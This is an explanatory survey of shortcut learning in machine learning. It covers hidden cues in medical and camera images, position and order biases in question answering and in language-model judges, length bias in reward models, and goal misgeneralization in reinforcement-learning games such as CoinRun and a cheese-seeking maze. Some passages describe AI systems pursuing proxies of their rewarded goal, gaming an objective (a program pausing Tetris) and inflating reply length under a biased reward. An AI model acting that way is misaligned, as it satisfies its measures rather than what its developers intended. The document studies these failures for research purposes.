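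DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good result at a new hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut. If hospitals everywhere use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, a network that recognises those machines would do fairly well at every hospital. Comparing results between hospitals would not expose the shortcut.

### Race and diet

In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task radiologists normally can't do. The networks had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

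The researchers tested whether body mass index or disease could explain the result. Predicting race from body mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55, and predicting it from the patients' diseases gave 0.61, so neither explains it. They also filtered the X-rays, and the networks still predicted race far better than chance from some images that kept only the finest detail and no longer looked like X-rays to people. The information seems to be spread across the whole image and across levels of detail, so removing any one region or level would not get rid of it.

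This study shows only that race can be recovered from the images, not that a network trained to diagnose pneumonia uses it. Testing that would require changing the traces of race without changing the signs of disease, which is hard when nobody can locate the traces. Still, leaving race off the list of inputs wouldn't keep the information from a network, just as removing names would not have hidden gender in the résumés at Amazon.

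Knee X-rays also carry some information about what people eat and drink. In *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

Eating refried beans has no plausible effect on how a knee looks in an X-ray, so the networks probably picked up other variables that are correlated with diet, such as the clinic, the X-ray machine or the patient's sex. The study shows that diet can be weakly predicted from these X-rays, but not that a network trained to detect arthritis uses diet. It also shows that a better-than-chance prediction reveals little about the body. An AUC of 0.73 for a more plausible target, such as the risk of some disease, might have been mistaken for a medical discovery.

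### Camera and compression traces

A visual encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. A search program, for instance, can find similar pictures by comparing their embeddings. Encoders are supposed to represent what a picture shows. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 47 encoders also keep traces of how someone took and processed the picture, including many that people can't see.

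To test for traces of image processing, the researchers altered ImageNet pictures and trained a linear classifier to identify the alteration from each picture's embedding. Encoders trained on pictures and captions, such as CLIP, kept the most information about the alterations. With the best of these encoders, the classifier picked the correct JPEG compression setting out of six more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

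Recovering the camera is harder to test fairly, because people use different cameras for different subjects. If bird photographers prefer one manufacturer, a classifier could identify the manufacturer by recognising birds. Ramos and colleagues therefore blacked out the central 95% of each picture, leaving only a thin frame, and ensured that no photographer's work appeared in both the training and test sets. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was above 20% for every CLIP-type encoder and above 30% for some.

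These results show that camera traces can be recovered. To test whether the traces affect how encoders compare images, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes from the same angle with both a recent smartphone and an older digital camera. They gave each encoder one photograph as a query and had it search for the matching one from the other type of camera. In one version of the test, the wrong pictures all came from the same type of camera as the match, and in another they came from the same type as the query. Every encoder did worse in the second version, and one that had been almost perfect fell below 85%. The encoders were rating some pictures of a different subject as more similar to the query than the match was, when those pictures came from the same type of camera as the query.

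JPEG compression had a comparable effect on classification. Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by the labels of its nearest neighbours, the pictures with the most similar embeddings. Accuracy changed considerably when they compressed pictures of the correct class differently from all the others, an arrangement they describe as extreme. When they assigned compression settings at random, accuracy was only slightly below normal. The nearest-neighbour method also limits what these results can establish, because it compares whole embeddings and any trace in them affects the result. A classifier trained on the same embeddings might learn to give camera traces no weight.

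In *Invisible Shortcuts*, a later paper from the same group, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue that encoders keep these traces because they help to predict what is in the picture. In a large sample of captioned web photographs, pictures of football had longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differed between pictures of birds and kitchens. A network that can detect such settings has a small advantage in guessing the subject.

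Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class. They then trained ResNet-50 on several versions of the data, varying the share of pictures that received their class's setting instead of a random one. When compression was unrelated to class, the trained network kept almost no recoverable trace of it, although every picture was still compressed. As the relation became stronger, the trace became easier to recover. Accuracy eventually fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed by the same scheme as the training set. Both test sets contained the same objects, so the difference shows that the network used compression to classify them.

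The researchers found that the compression setting was easy to recover from inside every network after the first two of its five stages. In the later stages, where the object is identified, it became harder to recover in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but easier in a network trained with a strong correlation. Examining only the early stages would therefore not show which of the two networks depended on compression.

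How far this happens with natural data is less certain. The association between compression and class in ordinary ImageNet is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three equally large sets of web photographs in which the association between subject and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Camera type interfered more with recognition after training on the most strongly associated set. Tests of how well camera settings could be recovered were less conclusive and did not clearly match this result. The researchers treat interference as the measure that matters.

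Training only on generated images doesn't remove the problem. Networks trained on images from Stable Diffusion were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as those trained on ordinary ImageNet, although no camera had taken the images and the researchers had compressed them all in the same way. The generator had probably learned to imitate the traces in its training data. Blurring images, shifting their colours and turning some of them grey during training helped. Together with the usual random alterations, these changes raised ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%.

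These traces are useful for some tasks. Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks most sensitive to compression were also better at distinguishing generated pictures from real photographs. For that task, fine pixel patterns are much of the evidence a network should use, and the object in the picture is irrelevant.

### Two instruments in 2026

Researchers reported two more cases in October 2026, both from laboratories with little data. Photoacoustic imaging makes blood vessels visible by sending light into tissue and recording the ultrasound that comes back. *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* that used images from four such devices and two studies of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. A network identified the device behind each image with 100% accuracy, even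 though some of the devices were the same model. The variable is therefore the individual machine, and a designer would be unlikely to list anything that specific.

That result shows that the device can be identified from the data. The researchers also trained networks to distinguish patients from healthy people while varying how strongly the device correlated with the disease. When the two were correlated, the networks used the device as a shortcut. Because the researchers controlled the correlation, the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But a small study could easily create such a correlation by accident, for example by scanning its patients in one hospital and its healthy volunteers in another.

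In the other case, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from X-ray patterns. When X-rays pass through or bounce off a crystal, they form bright peaks called Bragg reflections, whose positions depend on the arrangement of the atoms. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026), both networks started from one trained on ImageNet and were last trained on the same 250 experimental patterns, but one was also trained on simulated patterns in between.

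The two networks received the same patterns and were similarly accurate in conventional tests. Attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect an output, indicated that the network with the extra stage relied on the Bragg reflections and the other on background texture and pixel noise. The networks also differed in how well they held up under altered conditions. The tests under altered conditions are the more important evidence of which cues the networks used, since a map alone has the same weakness as the heatmap of the horse tag. A physicist would have named the Bragg reflections as the basis of both networks' estimates, and would have been wrong about the network without the extra stage.

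## Position, order and length as cues in images and text

Some cues lie in how data are arranged, such as where a patch is in a photograph, which sentence of a passage holds the answer, or which option comes first in a list. Designers can easily overlook these cues, as they can watermarks and scanner marks.

### Colour fringes

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) wanted a network to learn about objects without labels. They trained it on pairs of neighbouring patches from photographs to predict which of eight positions the second patch had relative to the first. They expected the task to require some knowledge of objects, such as that an animal's ear is above its cheek.

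"Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction" describes a network trained to predict the relative position of two patches from the same photograph. To stop it from relying on lines and textures that run from one patch into the next, the researchers left a gap of half a patch between the two and shifted each patch at random by up to seven pixels. The network could still use colour fringes produced by the lens. A lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras the green part of the picture comes out a little smaller than the red and blue parts. The resulting green and magenta fringes depend on where a patch lies relative to the centre of the lens, so a network that detects them can locate both patches in the photograph and work out their relative position without any knowledge of objects.

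The researchers noticed the problem when they found that some patches the network represented as similar had nothing in common except their place in the frame. To test how much the fringes reveal about position, they trained another network to predict a patch's coordinates. On the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the green–magenta contrast raised the error to 0.321. Selecting the best tenth of images lowers both of the network's errors, so the rise is better evidence than the comparison with guessing.

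One fix was to remove that contrast. The other was to keep only one of the three colour channels in each patch and fill the rest with noise, since a single channel cannot show a shift between channels. Both worked about equally well.

*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016) later encountered the same problem with fringes when training a network to rearrange shuffled tiles. It also found a simpler shortcut, because neighbouring tiles tend to have similar brightness and contrast. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) points out that fringes vary from lens to lens, which makes them an imperfect cue.

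### Zeros around the edge

A convolutional network's filters are the same everywhere, but the network can still pick up where things are in a picture because of how it handles the edges. A filter centred on an edge pixel needs neighbours that lie outside the picture, and many networks fill those places with zeros, which is called zero padding.

Take a row of seven identical pixels and a filter that adds each pixel to its left and right neighbours. With a zero at each end, three layers of this filter give:

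| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After layer 1 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| After layer 2 | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| After layer 3 | 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

The input is the same everywhere, but after three layers each value shows how far the pixel is from the nearest edge. A filter that gave more weight to the left neighbour would also distinguish left from right. Without padding, the row gets shorter at each layer and the remaining values are all equal: 3, then 9, then 27.

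Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether two networks trained on ImageNet encode position. They kept the networks fixed and trained a small readout network to turn their internal features into a map of horizontal position. On natural photographs, the map's correlation with the true positions was 0.742 for VGG-16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.012 when the readout network worked directly from the photographs. On a blank white image, which has no content to indicate position, the correlations rose to 0.873 for VGG-16 and 0.994 for ResNet-152.

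Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered its correlation from 0.742 to 0.381. Adding a border of zeros to the readout network raised that network's score from 0.012 to 0.274, and doubling the border's width raised it to 0.397. Padding is therefore a major source of the position information.

Evidence that networks use position information is less clear. Islam and colleagues trained VGG-16 from scratch to label the object at each pixel, and it scored 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without. But padding also keeps a network's internal maps at full size, so lost position information may not explain the whole drop. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), found that position information can help or hurt, depending on the task.

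These results qualify the claim by Geirhos and colleagues that a convolutional network could not have learned to sort stars and moons by location. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that position information survives even when a network averages its features over the whole picture before classifying it, as many convolutional networks do. A convolutional network with zero padding might therefore be able to learn the location shortcut.

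### Answers in the first sentence

Before chatbots, a typical question-answering model took a question and a passage and marked where the answer began and ended in the passage. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested what such a model learns when the answers are always in the same place. The researchers trained BERT, a widely used language model, only on examples from SQuAD with an answer in the first sentence. SQuAD is a standard collection of questions about short passages, and 28,263 of its training examples, about a third, met this condition.

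The scores below are F1, which measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Training of BERT | All test questions | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-sentence answers only | 37.5 | 85.8 | 12.1 |
| The same, with a correction for position | 81.6 | 85.2 | 79.8 |
| Full training set | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.6 |

BERT scored 85.1 after training on a random sample of the same size, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. An ordinary test would not have revealed the failure, because all its answers would also have been in the first sentence.

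When Ko and colleagues shuffled the sentences in the same training passages, the overall score recovered to 81.9. The questions and answers had not changed, so the position of the answers had caused the earlier drop. Shuffling is a poor remedy, though, because a model cannot learn to reason across sentences from a scrambled passage.

Their correction works by supplying the position cue during training. For each word *i*, the model estimates a probability *p*ᵢ that the answer starts there. A second estimate, *b*ᵢ, depends only on how often training answers fall in that sentence. Training grades the combination

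softmax(log *p*ᵢ + *g* log *b*ᵢ)

where *g* is a learned weight and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Since *b* already accounts for the position of the answers, the model improves the combination mainly by learning other evidence. At test time only *p* remains.

The experiment shows that a model can learn this shortcut from a skewed data set, but it is limited evidence about ordinary practice. BERT trained on all of SQuAD, as published, did equally well wherever the answer was (last row of the table).

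### Reordering the options

Each option in a multiple-choice question has a position in the list and usually a letter. To test whether a language model relies on these cues, an experimenter reorders the options and checks whether the model still chooses the same content. If its choice changes with the order but not when the same prompt is repeated, the model's answer to that question depends on the order.

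Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, so that each option appeared in every position. They counted a flip whenever a model's answer to a question changed between rotations.

| Model | Accuracy | Questions with a flip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% |
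| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% |

These models are small or older, and several rotations give more chances to flip than a single swap would. On easier school science questions, the rates were between 6% and 30%.

Tests of larger models have given conflicting results on whether the order of answer options matters. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options of law school admission questions for eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both since replaced by newer models), and found no meaningful effect on performance. The strongest of them answered 97% to 99% correctly, which left little room for an effect, since a model that is right 98% of the time in both orders can switch between right and wrong on at most 4% of questions. But in a test by Gu and colleagues (2025), reported in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026), shuffling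 the options of medical questions lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4% to 6%.

Besides favouring particular answer letters, models can be swayed by the order of options they consider unlikely. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested two smaller models on questions with 20 options, of which only three were serious candidates. Shuffling all the options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers. Leaving the candidates in place and shuffling only the other options still changed 15.3%, although the model gave those options almost no probability when it assessed each option separately. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 11.0% and 6.0%.

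An experimenter can also create a position cue within a single prompt. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models prompts whose solved examples all had "(A)" as the right answer. This shifted the models' answers to new questions, and their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. The models are now old, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but not how large it is in current models.

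### Language models as judges

Developers often have a language model choose the better of two answers. If the model picks whichever answer comes first, its choice flips when the answers are swapped. Earlier studies found such flips in 25% to 50% of comparisons, according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). Norman and colleagues tested more recent judges in March and April 2026 and measured flips for 16 of them. The median flip rate was 9% on a chat benchmark and 17% on a harder one. They turned off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, which may have affected the rates.

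*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five language models from 2026 as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of the answers hardly changed their verdicts, a further improvement on earlier judges. The study sent every original prompt twice to measure how many verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted that number from the number that changed after a swap.

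The same experiment included eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing text. All eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, even though the prompt had told every judge to ignore the answers' order and length.

Other recent measurements show a much larger effect of order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose between two summaries, and swapping the order of the summaries reversed from 24% of verdicts (for GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (for DeepSeek-V3.1). The judges were older models, but the task may also contribute to the difference. Order has the most influence when two answers are close in quality, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes, and two summaries of the same text may often be close.

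A judge's position bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another, as results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show. On the chat benchmark, Norman and colleagues found that the first position's share of wins was only 4 percentage points away from an even split. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, swapping the order changed the outcome in some way for 908 pairs. The model chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for just one.

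### Why averaging hides the reliance

A common remedy for a judge's bias toward the first answer is to run both orders and average the verdicts. Suppose a judge estimates that answer A is better than answer B by *d* (negative if B is better), and adds a bonus *b* to whichever answer comes first. When A comes first, the judge chooses A if *d* + *b* > 0. When B comes first, it chooses A if *d* − *b* > 0. If the estimated difference is larger than the bonus, the two verdicts agree. If it is smaller, the judge chooses the first answer both times, so each answer wins once and the average is a tie.

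If 40 of 100 pairs were so close that position decided the verdict, averaging over both orders would turn those 40 into ties. The averaged results would favour neither position, but the judge would still be biased towards one, and anyone who used it with a single order would get 40 verdicts decided by position. Averaging also loses information, because A may have been slightly better in many of the ties. It is still useful for comparing two systems fairly.

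Averaging over questions can also hide reliance on position. A judge that always chose the first answer in mathematics and the second in essays could still split its choices evenly overall. Hanna and Feng found a real case in which averaging hid this reliance. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to reason before answering, its accuracy became much more even across answer positions, with the standard deviation falling from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points, but it flipped on 53% of questions, about as many as before.

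Repeating a test in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias, at 19 points from an even split.

Removing order from the input prevents a model from using it. Hanna and Feng did this by showing models one option at a time and having them score each separately. The models could then no longer compare options, and their accuracy on questions with an option such as "all of the above" was 12 to 23 points lower than with the usual list.

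### Longer replies

A reward model scores replies according to how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use the scores to train language models. It learns from pairs of replies in which a person has chosen one. In the usual method, the predicted probability that someone prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is

σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two scores and σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

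Longer replies are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference data, according to the evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). A reward model whose score rises with length will therefore fit the choices better than one that ignores length, even though the formula it is trained with has no term for length. For this reason, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat a reward model's preference for longer replies as the same kind of shortcut as a classifier's reliance on backgrounds.

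A language model trained with a reward that favors longer replies can learn to write more than it needs to. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training with such a reward doubled Qwen3-8B's average reply on one benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments). A training method that adjusted rewards for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the model's benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so a large improvement did not require longer replies.

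Recent reward models can be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. The right answer came in a concise version of about 171 words and a padded one of about 477, while wrong answers averaged 184 words. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the concise version but often ranked the right answer first once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent a bias toward length, were less accurate when the right answer was padded and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one.

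To reduce length bias in a reward model, Fein and colleagues propose finding the direction in its internal activity that separates padded from concise answers, and subtracting it. In the DeBERTa model, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark.

In one standard set-up, length has little overall effect on language models used as judges. For all 21 judges in the study by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. They warn that this may not hold for other instructions and tasks. A correlation over many pairs could also miss a judge that rewards length on some questions and penalises it on others.

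Length is sometimes relevant, since some requests call for a detailed reply. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward also lowered the reward model's accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer reply because their request called for it.

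## Level layout in procedurally generated games

An agent in a video game can also learn where the reward usually is instead of what it looks like. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies, saws and lava. In the usual version, the coin is always at the right end, next to a wall.

CoinRun uses procedural generation, in which a program builds each level at random, with new platforms, gaps and enemies. Memorisation is useless because a series of jumps that works in one level will fail in the next. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games that researchers use to test whether agents cope with levels they have never seen. The agent receives a 64 × 64 pixel image of the screen.

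### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the end of the level. Touching the coin ended the level and gave a reward of 10, the only reward available. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

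This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent acts competently in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. The reward was correct, unlike in the Tetris example, where the program satisfied its objective by pausing the game. But going to the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the number it collects is by itself weak evidence that it is seeking them. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had a small effect on their behavior.

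Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training method and a network with memory. They also made the coin invisible to the trained agent, and its average reward hardly changed. This is good evidence that the agent was not using the coin, because the agent and the game were otherwise the same.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with the coin at a random position. The agent collected 59.13% of the coins, while a baseline that always moved right and sometimes jumped collected 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may not be a response to the coin, because the trained agent avoids monsters and lava, so it gets further and passes more coins. Testing the trained agent with an invisible coin is a better control, since the baseline differs from the agent in skill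 as well as in not seeing the coin. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it.

Armstrong and colleagues then tried a remedy in which a person supplied the missing information, a single bit, by choosing between two reward functions. Their program had produced these from unlabelled pictures of 50 of the new levels. One rewarded reaching the coin, and the other rewarded reaching the right-hand end. After further training on the coin reward in the new levels, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins. However, the researchers were testing their own company's proprietary method, and their agent, unlike the standard one, had practised in levels with displaced coins.

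### The actor and the critic

The agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments have two outputs. One, the actor, is the policy, which chooses the next action. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimate helps to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. For a single step, a simplified version of the judgement is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

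where *r* is the reward for the step, *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) are the critic's estimates before and after it, and γ, here 0.999, makes later rewards count slightly less. If δ is positive, training makes the action more likely. In a test level, the agent follows the actor and nothing consults the critic. Both outputs work from the same convolutional layers, so one might expect them to depend on the same cues.

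To find out what the critic responded to, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 pictures from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no clear difference.

They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An agent trying to reach the place with the highest estimate would stop at the wall, or come back after passing it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time.

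The critic had therefore learned to respond to the end of the level, probably to the wall itself, while the actor had learned to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's rule a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The formula suggests how this could happen. In training, each step to the right brought the agent closer to the wall and tended to raise the critic's estimate, so training favoured moving right. No training level had anything beyond the wall, so the actor could not learn to stop there.

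The actor's rule is also an unusual shortcut. The actor relies on the picture to avoid hazards, but its general direction of movement could be nearly the same whatever the picture shows. A list of every variable the actor responds to could therefore omit the tendency that makes it miss the coin.

### Many layouts and one coin position

Even 100,000 different levels did not prevent this. Researchers working with the original version of CoinRun had already measured how the number of training levels affects an agent's performance. They trained two networks for each number of levels and tested them on both the training levels and new ones. Some of the results are below.

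| Levels in training | Training levels completed | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | almost 100% | 62–64% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 73–75% |
| 10,000 | 99.4–99.5% | 97–98% |
| 100,000 | 99.4–99.6% | 99.3% |

With 100 training levels, the critic's value estimate rose smoothly during a level and depended mostly on irrelevant background objects. The network had apparently memorised how many steps were left. It received one image at a time and had no memory, so it could not have counted steps and must have learned to recognise the scenery and how far each scene was from the end. This was immediately apparent on new levels, so it counts as overfitting rather than a shortcut.

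Networks trained on many levels had internal features that picked out coins, enemies and saws. To test the saw feature, researchers edited one network's weights to blind it to saws. The share of levels it failed because of a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its failures from other hazards hardly changed. When they made the saws invisible to the unedited network, the share rose to 32.20%, so the network must have had another way of detecting saws.

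Varying the platforms and hazards in these levels taught the networks to handle new ones. However, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so training could not teach them to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

One of these networks had probably learned to treat a coin beside a wall as a sign that the level was nearly over. In ordinary levels, it seemed to be after the coin. Its estimated chance of success once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall and looked like a coin. But when researchers later tested the same network in levels with displaced coins, it ran past them to the end, and coins away from the end generally no longer raised its estimate.

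### Corners, colours and keys

Procgen also includes a maze game in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. This takes more skill than running right, because each maze is new and the agent has to work out the route from the picture.

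They then trained other agents with the cheese at random positions inside a square region in that corner, using a larger region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. However, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, since going to the corner was by then an imperfect way to find the cheese.

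Another version of the maze removed position as a cue by placing the goal, a yellow diagonal line, at random during training. The trained agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. In an earlier version of the experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem chose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it also favoured colour over shape.

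In training, the reward came only from an object that was both yellow and a diagonal line. Nothing indicated which property mattered, so neither choice is wrong in itself. This is the same kind of conflict test as the cat with an elephant's skin, with colour in place of texture.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes, such as a red cross or a blue ring. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, including some with a new colour or shape. In these mazes, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did.

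The size of the objects may explain the difference. Procgen's maze game fits a grid of 25 by 25 squares into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, so an object is two or three pixels wide and shows very little of its shape. Brown and Young used mazes of 8 by 8 squares in pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, so each square is about 16 pixels wide. If so, the 89% reflects what was easy to see more than any general preference for colour.

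Brown and Young also trained 96 of their agents in two stages, with a different goal object in each. Features of the first object continued to attract the agents after the second stage, even when those features were not part of the second goal. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents became more attracted to it and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably, so its last training task is not enough to predict which cues it will follow.

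In Langosco and colleagues' keys and chests game, the misleading cue was part of the task. An agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using them to open chests, and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key led to a reward, and an agent could do well by simply collecting keys and opening chests when it met them. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

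The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner. Even in training, collecting keys was not quite the same as opening chests, but keys are a frequent and early sign of reward, which may have made them easier to learn from.

### What a maze network responded to

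*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of the networks from Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment did not steer the mouse only toward the top right corner. The network had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. The researchers ran it in more than 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

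Unlike CoinRun scores, this figure does not need to be corrected for accidental successes. The mazes have no loops, so once the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, a mouse heading for the corner cannot run into the cheese by accident.

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict from the maze whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Always predicting that it would is right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

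- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps to the cheese from the point where the routes separate
- the straight-line distance between that point and the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each of the three distances increased. The straight-line distance from the separation point is the most informative, because a mouse that takes the shortest path should respond to the number of steps instead. Yet the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line, even when the researchers controlled for the number of steps. They are less confident about this effect than about the effect of the number of steps.

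Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it represents the maze as 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and 11 of them seemed to track the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information or only contained it, the researchers replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The most likely action at the separation point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

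They could also steer the mouse by setting just one of 32,768 values, in a single channel, to a high level. The mouse then often headed for the matching place in the maze, as if there were cheese there. But the edit failed for some places, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of using the cheese's position.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines a later part of the same network, where many channels can be read as directions such as "go up" or "go right". These directions led to the cheese when it was in the top right region, but often still led to the top right when the cheese was elsewhere. Together with the cheese-tracking channels, this suggests that the network represents the cheese's location but does not always use it to choose actions.

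These findings do not overturn the original result. Mini and colleagues also tested networks trained with the cheese in a single corner square or a two-by-two region, and those networks did not pursue cheese outside the five-by-five region. The mouse in the best-known version of the experiment may therefore be seeking only the corner. With a wider training region, position was one of several influences on the mouse's behavior.

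### How common the exceptions have to be

The obvious remedy is to include training levels in which the cues conflict. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents went for the coin much more reliably, and raising that percentage helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent then handled coins placed anywhere.

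It is surprising that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough. An agent that ignored the coin would still collect it in the other 98%, and by accident in many of the rest. If it hit 55% of the randomly placed coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' baseline did, it would miss fewer than 1% of coins overall. In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of the birds were on the wrong background, and the standard network still got only 60% right in its worst group. One likely reason is that the network could memorise 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, whereas the agent saw 2,000 levels with randomly placed coins (2% of 100,000), each of which looks different at every step.

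Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show that 2% is not enough in every game. They built three small grid games, one with cheese in a corner, one with cheese on a dish, and one with keys and chests, and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the misleading one. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal when this share was below about 10% in the corner game and in keys and chests, or below about 1% in the dish game.

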